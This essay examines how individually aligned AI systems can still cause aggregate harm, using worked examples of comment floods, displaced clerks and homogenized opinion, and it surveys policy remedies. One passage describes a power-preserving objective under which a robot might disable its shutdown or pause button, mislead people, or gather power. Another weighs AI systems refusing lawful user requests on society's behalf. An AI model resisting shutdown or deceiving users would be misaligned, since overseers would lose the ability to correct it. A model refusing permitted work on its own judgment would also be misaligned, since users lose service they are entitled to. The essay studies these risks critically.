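One of Großmann's examples is software that tells police where to patrol. In a simplified version, two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance officers recorded 11 crimes in the north last month and 10 in the south. The software sends the patrol north. Officers then record crimes only in the north, so the gap grows and the software never sends them south. Großmann cites a 2018 study by Ensign and others, which found that such feedback loops can escalate even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

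He also points out that AI can change the values it is supposed to follow. Suppose a developer surveys users about immigration each year to check whether its assistant reflects their opinions. If the assistant gradually persuades users of its own view, the survey will show alignment improving even though the assistant has not changed.

Großmann adds that rare failures accumulate. A system that fails once in a million conversations will fail 1,000 times a day if it has a billion conversations a day. This is a different kind of aggregate harm, because each failure is a fault and better alignment would reduce their number.

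The argument is strongest against anyone who treats alignment as sufficient reason to proceed with AI development. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of human extinction and wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". He objects that such a time may never come, and that waiting for it could delay measures that institutions need now.

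But the claim that "alignment does not generally compose" allows for cases where it does, such as the sepsis teams with a safety lead. Engineers also build reliable machines from parts that guarantee nothing alone, by working out which combinations are dangerous. Großmann's argument shows that nobody can assume alignment will carry over to a group, but it doesn't rule out finding conditions under which it would. The lack of a complete guarantee is also no reason to think the idea of alignment is defective, since brakes alone don't make a car safe either.

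### Blaming misalignment for every bad outcome

Someone could extend alignment to cover aggregate harm by calling any system that contributes to such harm misaligned. Großmann warns that this would make the term untestable. An intention can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have endorsed. If nobody chooses between these meanings beforehand, almost any bad result can be called unintended afterwards. He compares this with negligence law, under which a court asks what someone could have known at the time, not just what the outcome was.

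He is right about labels applied in hindsight, but a standard that includes effects on society can still be set in advance. Suppose that before the writing assistant launches, regulators require officials to read an average of at least eight comments per group. Groups with the assistant send 100 comments and the others send 10. If *x* is the share of groups that use it, the average number read is 10 − 4.5*x*, which falls below eight once more than about 44% of groups have the assistant.

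Anyone could test this, so the warning about hindsight does not rule out a standard for society. But the assistant behaves the same before and after adoption passes 44%. It would be odd to start calling it misaligned at that point, and doing so would not help its developer work out what to fix. The standard makes more sense as a test of how many groups use the assistant and how the agency responds than as a test of the model.

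### Harms that alignment leaves, causes or reduces

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the risks they study into three classes. The first would persist however well developers aligned their models, and consists of overloaded agencies, more content than anyone has time to check, and citizens' loss of leverage. The second consists of side effects of alignment methods, namely less varied opinions, models that flatter users, and developers' values entering public offices. Alignment research could reduce the risks in the third class, such as explanations that don't match a system's real reasoning.

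Displacement, homogenization and concentrated power do not each fit into one class.

| Harm | What better alignment would leave | What alignment methods cause | What better alignment would reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Lost jobs and missed hires | Little | Little, and it might add to job losses |
| Homogenization | Employers that share one accurate ranking | Training that favours the most popular answer | Sameness that users did not ask for |
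| Concentrated power | Workers and citizens whom institutions no longer need | Developers' rules in public offices | Official decisions that nobody can check |

Displacement fits the first class best, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that alignment does nothing to prevent it. But "independent of alignment" understates the problem, since a more reliable claims system could displace more clerks, and a more obedient system is more useful to a minister who wants to rule alone. None of the three classes covers harms that grow as alignment improves.

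They put homogenization among the harms that alignment methods cause, which is right for the assistant that learned to give every story a hopeful ending. But the town whose residents all followed one accurate model would have made worse collective decisions however the developer had trained the model, as long as it gave everyone the same answer. Developers can address the first case by training for variety, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that this may make models somewhat less consistent and safe. The town needs residents who think for themselves, or several models that make different mistakes.

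Power is a matter of alignment, safety and security. Better ways of checking a model's reasons would help a claimant challenge a refusal, but they would not restore the bargaining power of officers whom the ministry has replaced.

### Accident, misuse and structure together

People also sort AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks, and aggregate harm seems to belong in the third category. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risk, but its objection to the first two categories applies more broadly. Krueger thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and "misuse" suggests a villain. He expects that, more often, somewhat selfish people will accept a risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He considers most existential risk from AI structural, like climate change.

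Commenters disagreed about what the words imply. Rohin Shah replied to Krueger that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can sound as if nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, had already described a case that none of the usual labels fits well, in which an AI system gives a group of people what they want by using up future or distant resources that they don't care about. The group did not set out to do harm, the system did not pursue its own goals, and nothing went wrong by mistake.

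A single flood of public comments could involve misuse, accident and structural causes. A lobbyist might misuse an assistant to send thousands of comments and delay a rule. A faulty assistant might accidentally send the same comment twice. Honest groups might send more comments because writing them takes less effort, and the assistant's developer might have known this would happen and launched it anyway. Identity checks, better software and a limit on comments would each deal with part of the flood. An official who classifies all of it as structural may miss the parts that are easiest to fix.

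### Disagreements about words and about work

Steven Byrnes, another commenter on Krueger's post, suggested replacing "accident" everywhere with a description, such as an event that the people who ran the code did not intend, to see whether the objection was only to the word. Krueger said his objection would remain, partly because the description still assumes there is one piece of code to blame.

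The same test removes much of the dispute about alignment. Christiano and LaCroix could both accept that the insurer's system does what the insurer wants and that the clerks lose their jobs. They differ over whether to call the system aligned. LaCroix also calls police software misaligned, because arrest records are a poor measure of crime, while Großmann uses such software to show that alignment isn't enough. Either way, the police need to stop the software from learning only from the places where it sends them.

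However, Fearnley and Habli point out that the boundaries of a field help determine which risks get funding and whose expertise counts. An institute that investigates "security" will probably hire people who know about cyberattacks, not labour economists. But setting up another institute with a different name could fix this, and that is easier than agreeing on what "safety" means.

Other disagreements remain after the test. If aligned agents could eliminate most of these harms by bargaining, Obadia's kind of research would deserve a large share of the funding. The case of the thousand groups suggests that much of it should go to enforcement instead, because the agents' deal fails without enforcement. Developers also have to decide how much consistency to give up for variety, whichever definition they use.

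The most consequential disagreement is about timing. If aligning each system were enough, a government could put off other measures until developers had aligned their systems. If Großmann is right, an agency that waits could receive 100,000 comments in the same week that perfectly aligned assistants become available.

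## Building concern for aggregate effects into each system

A developer could try to prevent aggregate harm by giving each assistant a target that accounts for people other than its user. The target might be everyone's welfare, a rule chosen for all similar requests together, variety in the answers, or people's power to pursue their own goals.

Three ordinary requests show what each target would change. One of the thousand groups asks a system to draft one more comment on the proposed rule. An insurer asks a system to take over one clerk's work. A resident about to vote on a bypass asks whether it would reduce traffic. A directly aligned system would help with all three.

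### Everyone's welfare

Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal form of social alignment in which society has a complete and consistent ranking of every choice an AI system could face, and in which society itself builds, runs and fully controls the system. Society is then the principal, so only the problems of direct alignment remain. They offer this ideal as a benchmark and say it is unattainable in practice.

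A simple version scores each option by adding up how well everyone does:

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ measures how well the first person does, *w*₁ is the weight given to that person, and so on for everyone else. The system picks the option with the highest *W*. Utilitarians give everyone equal weight. If *u* is the amount a person can consume, equal weights turn the sum into a measure of economic efficiency, which doesn't depend on how consumption is distributed.

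Replacing the clerk saves the insurer $20,000 a year and costs her $5,000 if she finds a job at $45,000, so replacing her is better if every dollar counts equally. If a dollar matters five times as much to her as to the insurer's owners, her loss counts as $25,000 and keeping her is better. The system also has to guess whether she will find another job. If she might never work again, replacing her is better under equal weighting only when the chance of that is below one in three.

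Whether sending the comment does more good than harm depends on how many others the agency has received. If it has fewer than 10,000, officials can read one more and still read all the others. If it has 100,000, one more comment gets 0.055 readings on average and reduces the readings of other comments by 0.105, because officials have to sort it too. Sending it then raises the total value only if a reading of this comment is worth about twice as much as a reading of an average one.

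The resident's question is more worrying because a system that believes the bypass would help the town has a reason to give her whatever answer gets her to vote yes, even a false one. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that welfare formulas commonly leave out duties such as honesty, and that a bad formula will do harm even if the intentions behind it are good.

The assumption of a consistent ranking can also fail. Suppose the council could build the bypass, improve the buses or do nothing. One resident ranks these options bypass, buses, nothing; another ranks them buses, nothing, bypass; and a third ranks them nothing, bypass, buses. Majorities then prefer the bypass to the buses, the buses to nothing, and nothing to the bypass. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions and always avoid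 such problems, unless one person decides everything. A sum of utilities avoids this by counting how strongly people feel, but it requires measuring everyone's feelings on the same scale.

Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking, which covers only the choices on which society generally agrees and gives a system no instruction on the rest. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that saving lives is good and that a lender should not discriminate against minorities. A system violates social alignment if it makes a choice that society generally agrees it should have made differently.

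This is easier to defend, but it changes little in the three requests. It would stop the system from lying to the resident, but society has no agreed view on whether one group should send one more comment, and it generally lets firms cut costs. All thousand groups agree that ten comments each would be better than a hundred each, but that is a preference about the total, which no single assistant chooses.

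### One rule for all similar requests

A developer can ask what would happen if a model answered every similar request in the same way. The combined effect may be large even when the effect of each answer is too small to notice.

The bypass is a favorable case for this approach. If all 101 residents follow one model's verdict, the majority is right only as often as the model, which is 80% of the time. If the model explains the evidence instead, each resident might be right only 65% of the time, up from 60% without help, but the majority is right about 99.9% of the time if residents still err independently. Assuming full independence is optimistic, since a mistake in the explanation could mislead everyone at once. Even if that happened 5% of the time, the majority would be right about 95% of the time.

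The resident loses very little if the model withholds its verdict, because her own vote will rarely decide the result. A patient choosing a medicine would lose much more. A sensible rule would therefore treat questions that people decide together differently from those they decide for themselves.

Some developers already reason this way about their models' opinions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, points out that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and to avoid excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views". It applies similar reasoning to honesty, because a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the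 others.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's comparable document, the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), tells models not to avoid or censor topics in a way that, "if repeated at scale", could shut some viewpoints out of public life. OpenAI also wants its models to help users make their own decisions and, as it wrote when introducing an earlier version, to avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and what models can and cannot do.

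The companies' rules on concentrated power have focused on flagrant cases. Anthropic requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026). OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or eroding participation in civic processes. A welfare ministry that buys a system to decide disability claims breaks none of these rules, even though its officers lose leverage.

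The comment and the clerk are also hard to fit into the published rules. OpenAI sorts the risks into three broad categories: a model may pursue the wrong goal, make a mistake in carrying out the task, or follow a harmful instruction. An honest comment doesn't belong in any of them. OpenAI also says that model behaviour alone cannot address every risk. One of its examples of good behaviour is a model that writes a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify the business.

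Askell and colleagues give more weight to outsiders. They compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. But contractors follow codes that others write, and nobody has written one that limits how many comments a group may send or how many clerks an insurer may replace. Askell and colleagues also generally treat harm that a model causes directly as worse than harm that results from other people's free choices, such as a flood of comments produced by the choices of a thousand groups.

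A developer could still adopt comment-writing rules that do not disadvantage the user. Suppose the assistant began every comment with a one-line summary, and this reduced the effort of sorting each comment from 0.05 units to 0.02. Officials could then read 8.5 comments from each group instead of 5.5, even though every group still sent 100.

Finding a similar rule for the clerk's case is harder. A model that refused every request to replace human work couldn't build even a spreadsheet, while one that granted every such request would behave like a directly aligned system. A model could routinely suggest that the insurer retrain the clerk, but the insurer would still decide whether to do it.

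### Deliberate variety

Another rule is to choose at random among answers that are nearly equally good, instead of always giving the highest-scoring one. Similar models tend to give similar answers, so this could restore some of the variety a group loses when everyone consults them.

Suppose 50 residents ask an assistant to help them write to the council opposing a bypass. The assistant knows ten good reasons, which it scores from 87 to 90 out of 100 for persuasiveness. If it always uses the best one, the council receives 50 letters making the same point. If it picks one at random for each letter, the average score drops by 1.5 points to 88.5, and the council has about a 95% chance of hearing all ten reasons. This may even help the residents, because the fiftieth letter making the same point is unlikely to persuade anybody.

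Variety has a larger downside when the alternatives are clearly worse for the user. For example, mixing hopeful and bleak endings pleased fewer readers than always writing hopeful ones. Asking each reader which they wanted would have been better than either approach.

Varying the model's answer from resident to resident doesn't work either. Suppose the model is 80% confident that the bypass would reduce traffic, and it tells 80% of residents that it would and 20% that it wouldn't. If its confidence is justified, each resident is right only 68% of the time instead of 80%. The majority follows the model's original view, so it is still right 80% of the time. The random variation adds no information. A model should report the same conclusion to everyone, though it can usefully vary the reasons and evidence it offers.

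Giving every public comment a different structure and opening could make things worse, because officials will take longer to recognise a repeated argument. If sorting then takes 0.08 units per comment, officials can read only 2.5 comments from each group. The assistant could instead ask the group what it knows that others don't, such as how many fish its members caught last year. That takes the group a few minutes, but gives officials a reason to read the comment.

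Variety does nothing for the clerk, who is out of work whichever way the system processes her claims.

### Protecting people's power to choose

The other targets require someone to know what people want or which answers are good. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that avoids guessing people's actual goals. An AI agent with this objective tries to preserve and increase people's ability to reach a wide range of goals they might have.

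The robot first estimates how likely a person would be to achieve each possible goal if she pursued it. With the settings Heitzig and Potham used in their experiment, her power is

log₂(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

where *p*₁ is her chance of achieving the first goal, *p*₂ the second, and so on. If she can choose between two goals and achieve either for certain, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit. Eight certain options give her 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two goals, she has four possible goals with a 50% chance each, so the sum is 1 and her power is zero.

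Because the estimates allow for human mistakes, the robot would offer a manageable number of options rather than keep adding more, and it would sometimes ask for confirmation. In one simple case, where the person makes errors 10% of the time, it asks twice before obeying.

The robot combines people's power by dividing 1 by each person's sum and adding up the results. It then tries to keep this total low, now and in the future. Someone with two certain options adds a half to the total, and someone with only one adds 1. Taking away a person's last choice, by reducing their options from two to one, therefore adds a half. Giving more options to one other person who already has two can never make up for that, because that person adds only a half already.

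This protection weakens when more people stand to gain. Suppose three people have two options each, for a total of 1.5. If the robot takes one option from the first person and gives the other two ten options each, the total falls to 1.2, which counts as an improvement under the formula. A system whose actions affected millions of people could find many such trades.

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, even though it didn't know where the person wanted to go. This shows the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but a world with one person has no aggregate effects.

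In the three requests, the objective would favour people with few alternatives. Giving a second way of reaching officials to a small group that has only one would reduce the total by 0.5, while giving an eleventh to a trade association that has ten would reduce it by only 0.009. The robot would therefore give much more weight to drafting the small group's comment, provided it could distinguish the two groups.

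Suppose losing her job would cut the clerk's options from ten to five, while the savings would raise one owner's options from 100 to 120. Her loss adds 0.1 to the total and the owner's gain subtracts less than 0.002, so the robot would refuse to replace her. It would replace her if more than 60 owners or customers each gained that much.

The robot would probably give the resident useful evidence about the bypass, since people who are less uncertain can achieve more of their goals. But Heitzig and Potham warn that it might also mislead people about each other when the truth would make everyone less able to achieve their goals. For example, it might tell each resident that the neighbours have already agreed to share lifts, because people are more willing to share when they think others will.

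They list several other side effects. The robot might disable a button that would destroy it, to keep people from permanently losing its help. If it judged itself very useful, it might disable the pause button too. If it did research for people and was the only one able to understand some of the findings, it could acquire more power than they have. It could also shift power from some people to others, or from one time to another.

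Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether all this is undesirable, since the robot would do these things only when doing so increased people's combined power. They suggest adjustments, such as a penalty for misleading people about how others will behave, and call for independent attempts to find flaws. Their caution seems justified, because an insurer whose system refused to replace the clerk might reasonably want to switch it off, and this objective could give the system a reason to prevent that.

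### One system among many

Several of these targets need information that a system rarely has. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. For example, an assistant that drafts a public comment doesn't know how many comments the agency has already received.

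Developers can see more than a system can in one conversation. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal, but Anthropic does not see what groups write with other companies' models. An agency could help by publishing a running count of the comments it receives. In the clerk's case, the system would need to know how many other insurers plan to replace their staff this year, and those insurers have good reasons to keep their plans secret.

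Knowing the total would not be enough if the system ignored small effects. Once the agency has 100,000 comments, one more reduces the attention each of the others gets by about a millionth of a reading. An assistant that ignored effects this small would help write every comment, however many the agency received. But counting every small effect would require it to estimate and add up an enormous number of them for each request.

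Even a system that calculated the aggregate effects correctly might not prevent the harm, because a competitor could do the work it refused. Suppose it refuses to replace the clerk, and a rival offers to do her work for $40,000 a year instead of the $30,000 the first system would have cost. The insurer still saves $10,000 a year and the clerk still loses her job. If five suppliers could do the work, and each independently had an even chance of refusing, the chance that all five refused would be about 3%. The insurer might also run an open-weight model, which no supplier could withdraw.

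A system that maximised welfare and foresaw this would take the work itself, because refusing would cost the insurer $10,000 and save nobody's job. It would therefore do the same as a directly aligned system. Refusal helps only if no rival can do the work for less than the clerk's $50,000 salary. A developer well ahead of its competitors could keep her employed until one of them caught up.

Developers can expect to keep their customers if they supply variety, but not if they refuse work that customers value and rivals will do. A resident who gets the sixth-best argument against the bypass loses a point or two that she will probably never notice, so she has little reason to change assistants. The insurer, however, would notice losing $20,000 a year.

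Competition is also part of OpenAI's plan for protecting users. OpenAI gives businesses that build on its models broad latitude, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules for their users will be less competitive. That may well protect users from pointless restrictions. But a business that restricts its users for other people's benefit also becomes less competitive, since its users bear the burden and can go elsewhere.

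### The authority to overrule a user

A system that refuses a lawful and honest request for society's sake needs some authority to do so. OpenAI argues that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that its models should not pursue it on their own. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. The *Model Spec* therefore tells models not to act directly to benefit humanity unless someone instructs them to, and not to enforce laws or morality.

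Anthropic gives its model more discretion. Askell and colleagues want Claude to act in the most beneficial way when a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of other people or society. But for now they rank human oversight of AI above Claude's own ethics, because imperfect training could give Claude harmful values or mistaken views. That risk is also a reason to be wary of a model that overrules its users on society's behalf.

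An article in Lawfare asks what gives a company's document constitutional authority. Voters did not choose Anthropic to decide how many comments a group may send, and the group did not agree to let it. Korinek and Balwit similarly argue that a perfectly altruistic operator becomes a dictator if it misjudges what society wants or if society changes its mind. They think this risk is significant where no democratic process can correct the mistake.

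OpenAI's position does not entirely avoid the problem, because a company that trains its assistant to write as many comments as each group requests has also made a choice that affects every other group. The objection to overruling users is still stronger, because a user who gets what she asked for can at least decide what to do with it, while a user who is refused may never learn whose interests the system was protecting.

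Society could supply the missing authority by setting rules for AI systems. Korinek and Balwit favour this partly because a lending algorithm is easier to check for bias than the individual decisions of loan officers. They would rather tax automation that harms workers than ban it, with the revenue going to people who lose their jobs. With a tax, individual systems would also not have to decide whether a particular clerk should keep her job. LaCroix argues that better design cannot settle a conflict of interest between a system's principals and the people it affects. Institutions have to keep managing the conflict, and the people affected need a way to contest the result.

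### When one model serves nearly everyone

A defender of these targets can reply that a rule in a popular model can have a large effect because it applies to so many users. OpenAI describes its models as interacting with hundreds of millions of people. If one group sends 10 comments instead of 100, the total barely changes, but a developer that limited every user to 10 could change it a great deal. On this view, the developer should judge the rule by its combined effect, even if each comment matters little.

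That is right about the developer's responsibility, but the limit works for the assistant's users only if nearly every group uses that assistant. The table is based on the assumption that all the other groups send 100 comments. Without any limit, officials would read 5.5 from each group.

| Groups whose assistant limits them to 10 | Comments read from each limited group | Comments read from each other group |
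|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 14 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | – |

The limit leaves the assistant's own users better off only once it covers about 92% of groups. If it covers half of them, the developer would serve its users best by letting each send about 105 comments, more than they send now. If the developer wanted officials to read as many comments as possible, whoever wrote them, it would tell its users to send none. Officials would then read 8,000 comments instead of 5,500, but all of them would come from groups that use other assistants, so no developer could sell that assistant to a group that wanted officials to hear its case.

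Rules that put little burden on users don't need to cover such a large share of them. If half the groups used an assistant that added one-line summaries, officials would read 7 comments from every group instead of 5.5. A model used by half the residents could also give the council a much wider range of arguments, even if competing models didn't do the same.

A developer that did serve 92% of groups could make the limit work, but it would then decide how often almost every group in the country could address its government. As its share grew, its rule could do more good, but groups that objected would find it harder to switch to another assistant. An agency could impose the same limit on every group, whichever assistant they used, and a group that thought the limit unfair could challenge it in court.

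## Measuring and governing the whole population of systems

When an agency gives every group the same limit on comments, it sets a rule for the total, which no single assistant can do. A government could try something similar for jobs, beliefs and power by choosing an aim for all the country's AI systems and institutions together. Großmann likewise wants technical alignment work to complement political and institutional measures, not replace them.

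Such an aim needs five things: a quantity to measure, a baseline to compare it with, a way to tell how much of any change AI caused, a body with authority to act, and a way to correct the problem. The comment example has all five. Officials can count the comments they read from each group and compare that with the 10 they read before the assistants arrived. Nothing else changed, so the assistants caused the fall. The agency controls its own procedure and can limit submissions. For the larger harms, some of the five are missing.

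| | Employment | Variety of belief | Distribution of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Jobs, hires and pay | No agreed measure | No agreed measure |
| Baseline | Exists, but the choice of year matters | A few collections of older writing | Disputed, since power was already unequal |
| Attribution to AI | Partial | Small experiments only | Missing |
| Body with authority | Legislatures, central banks | None, perhaps rightly | Courts, parliaments and competition authorities, each for a part |
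| Correction | Taxes, payments, training | Few tools besides buying and building varied models | Exists, but weakens as power concentrates |

Employment has the fewest gaps, but someone still has to choose which quantity to track. A government could track the share of displaced workers who, a year later, earn at least 90% of their old pay. A clerk whose pay fell from $50,000 to $45,000 would just meet that threshold. This is a better goal than keeping the number of claims clerks constant, since the same reasoning would have preserved the jobs of lift attendants. But the figure would leave out the school leaver whom the insurer never hired, so the government would need another one for first jobs.

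Power has no natural unit, but one possible proxy is the tax revenue a government would lose in a month-long general strike, which shrinks as workers' share of revenue shrinks. A finance ministry could estimate it every year. But the estimate wouldn't change if the army replaced its drivers with AI, even though that would also affect who can stop a coup.

### What the available measurements can detect

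Developers' usage data can show which tasks people hand over to a model, possibly before any effect appears in employment figures. But each developer has data only on its own customers and decides what to publish. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers do not appear in anyone's data.

Statistical agencies track the whole labour market, but they often don't know who uses AI, and their surveys can miss small changes. Suppose a survey interviews 2,000 recent graduates each summer and finds 8% unemployed. The next year's rate would normally have to be nearly two percentage points higher for a statistician to rule out chance. Researchers in Denmark got better data by linking a survey of chatbot use to official pay records, though this method misses any loss that users and other workers share.

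Similarity scores can detect that models give nearly the same answers, if researchers control for the answers' length and shared subject. But they can't show how varied the answers people receive are, because that also depends on how many people use each model. Suppose five models each answer a question differently. If users are evenly divided among them, two randomly chosen users get the same answer 20% of the time. If one model has 60% of the users and the others have 10% each, that rises to 40%, even though the models' answers haven't changed. A useful measure would therefore combine similarity scores with market shares. Researchers would still have to find out whether people believed what they read.

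Researchers can use simulations to look for problems before they occur. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend using AI agents to stress-test institutions, for example by raising the number of comments until officials can no longer pick out the useful ones. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes comparing matched populations of agents under different institutions. If only the rules differ, any difference in the results is probably due to the rules.

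The simulated groups may not behave like real ones, though. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently act selfishly in one-round games where everyone would do better if all cooperated. A simulation with such agents could overestimate how many comments human volunteers would send, if those volunteers feel some restraint. The simulation would be more realistic if the volunteers let similar agents decide how many comments to send.

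A company can also improve a measurement without improving what it is supposed to measure. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes how Japanese regulators searched Meta's public library of advertisements to see how well the company was dealing with scams. Meta's staff worked out the most popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. By the end they were finding none, and a prominent legislator praised the improvement. Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta says this was not misleading, because the deletions also removed the advertisements from its platforms. But scams that nobody had searched for could have stayed up, so a regulator would do better to draw its own random sample of advertisements.

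Existing law does little to fill these gaps. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) points out that the monitoring required by the European Union's AI Act relies mainly on the companies that provide the systems. This monitoring covers technical faults and serious incidents, not long-term effects on society. For example, an insurer's claims system could pass every such check while the whole industry stopped hiring clerks.

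### Caps, fees and taxes

If the agency caps each of the thousand groups at 10 comments, it again receives 10,000 and can read them all. No group can gain by sending more, and if a group sends fewer, the agency reads fewer of its comments. The groups are also better off than before they had assistants, because they no longer spend an evening writing each comment. But many agencies have a legal duty to accept comments, so a cap might require new legislation.

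The cap also requires the agency to know which names belong to the same group. If 100 of the groups each register under ten names, the agency receives 19,000 comments and can read only about half. It then reads 5.0 comments from each honest group, fewer than the 5.5 it would read with no cap, and 50 from each dishonest group.

A fee discourages extra comments without forbidding them. Suppose groups would pay at least $10 to have officials read a new point, but only $1 to have them read a repetition. A $5 fee would stop the repetitions. But if 50 rich groups would pay $50 to have any comment read, even a repetition, they would still send 100 comments each. Officials would read 67 comments from each rich group and an average of 6.7 from each of the others. Charging only from the eleventh comment onwards would at least let a poor group make ten points for free.

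Neither rule can distinguish a group's eleventh good argument from an eleventh copy of the same argument. More generally, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that when contracts can't distinguish all the situations that matter, no common set of rules can eliminate all the loss of welfare. They therefore see a role for agents that give weight to other people's welfare. For example, an assistant might advise a group to drop a copy and keep the new argument, although a group that wanted attention could ignore the advice.

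Taxes work like fees but can also pay for compensation. Suppose an insurer could save $20,000 a year by replacing a clerk who earns $50,000, but would then have to pay a yearly tax equal to her lost income, which the government would give to her. If she would find a job at $45,000, the tax would be $5,000, so the insurer would still save $15,000 and she would lose no income. If she would never work again, the tax would be $50,000, which is more than the insurer would save, so it would keep her even if it didn't care about her welfare.

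A real tax office couldn't know beforehand which case it faced, so it would have to charge an average, which would be too low for some clerks and too high for others. A payment that covered a clerk's whole loss would also give her little reason to look for a better-paid job. A tax meant only to stop firms from destroying each other's sales could be simpler. In the example with 100 firms that share customers, any tax above 19.5 per replaced worker would be enough, because that is all a firm gains by replacing one.

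AI agents could respond to payments too. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) models a principal and an agent that both learn over time, where the agent's actions affect them both. The principal first estimates the smallest payments that would get the agent to take the actions the principal wants, then offers those payments. Because the payments only move money between the two, they raise the combined payoff only by changing what the agent learns to do. Under the model's assumptions, the average shortfall from the best possible result shrinks towards zero, but this requires a principal that wants the best result for everyone and can observe enough to estimate the payments.

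### Several suppliers and verified people

Governments can also influence AI through what they buy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public offices use several providers, keep their data portable, and be able to switch models without rebuilding their procedures. Suppliers have more reason to accommodate a public office that can replace them quickly.

Comparing the outputs of several models can also expose mistakes. Suppose a welfare ministry has to accept or reject 100,000 disability claims, and a model gets 5% of them wrong. With one model, the ministry makes 5,000 wrong decisions. If it runs two such models and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 9,500 claims, which officers can examine, and both are wrong on only 250. If half of each model's mistakes are the same as the other's, officers examine 5,000 claims and 2,500 errors go undetected. The ministry therefore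 needs models that make different mistakes, and buying the same model from two resellers would not help. It also has to keep enough officers to settle the disagreements, which preserves a little of their leverage.

An agency could enforce a cap on comments with *personhood credentials*, which would let people prove, without revealing who they are, that they are real and have not yet commented on a rule. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues favour this approach because it avoids a central collection of fingerprints or face scans. The credentials would prevent a person from commenting under ten names, but a group could still ask ten members to send the same text. People who struggled to get a credential would also lose their chance to comment.

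The same paper proposes "Institutional Safety Levels", under which more consequential uses of AI by officials automatically trigger stricter rules. A court could let AI draft internal memos with few formalities. If it wanted AI to recommend bail, it would have to tell the defendant, keep a full record, have a person approve the decision and allow an appeal. These rules would help a defendant challenge a bad recommendation. To address aggregate harm, the triggers would also have to depend on volume, because a tool that drafts honest legal claims is harmless when a court receives a hundred of them but may not be when it receives a million.

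### Rules for groups of agents

Where agents mostly deal with other agents, someone has to build institutions from scratch. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes governing groups of agents with explicit norms, continuous monitoring, prizes and sanctions. One of the main risks it discusses is collusion that an audit of a single agent can't detect.

An auditor who examined either of the two pricing agents alone would find that it served its seller and never communicated with its rival. An online marketplace that saw both prices and knew the sellers' costs could notice that each agent was charging 1.79, when competition would bring the price down to 1.47. It could then make price cuts more profitable by showing the cheaper product first. But it might have little reason to do so if it took a percentage of every sale.

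Sanctions can also go wrong. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design*, Truong, Huang and colleagues argue that institutions must make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, rather than simply punish more. Suppose a seller's agent raised its price because its materials cost more, and the marketplace suspended it for collusion. The seller would need to learn the reason for the suspension, present its invoices and be reinstated. Otherwise, agents might learn never to raise prices, or to punish each other in turn. The paper proposes testing such arrangements over many rounds while varying the models, the shared resource and the means of repair.

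Törnberg proposes seven principles for such institutions, including accountable authority, a variety of viewpoints, and ways to criticise and correct decisions. He illustrates them with MoltJournal, a journal for autonomous research agents whose rules researchers can program and observe. Results from a journal may not apply to a market, where an agent that loses an argument can still make money.

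### Taiwan's citizens' assembly

An assembly chosen by lot is harder to flood than a public consultation, since sending a hundred letters doesn't win a group more seats. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend standing assemblies on AI, and would require regulators to adopt each recommendation or publicly explain why not. They cite the Taiwanese assembly on deepfake advertisements and the 94% fall that followed, but the original sources support a weaker claim.

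The assembly met online on 23 March 2024, according to *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran it with the digital ministry and a Taiwanese university. Participants discussed how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information in general, not only fake advertisements.

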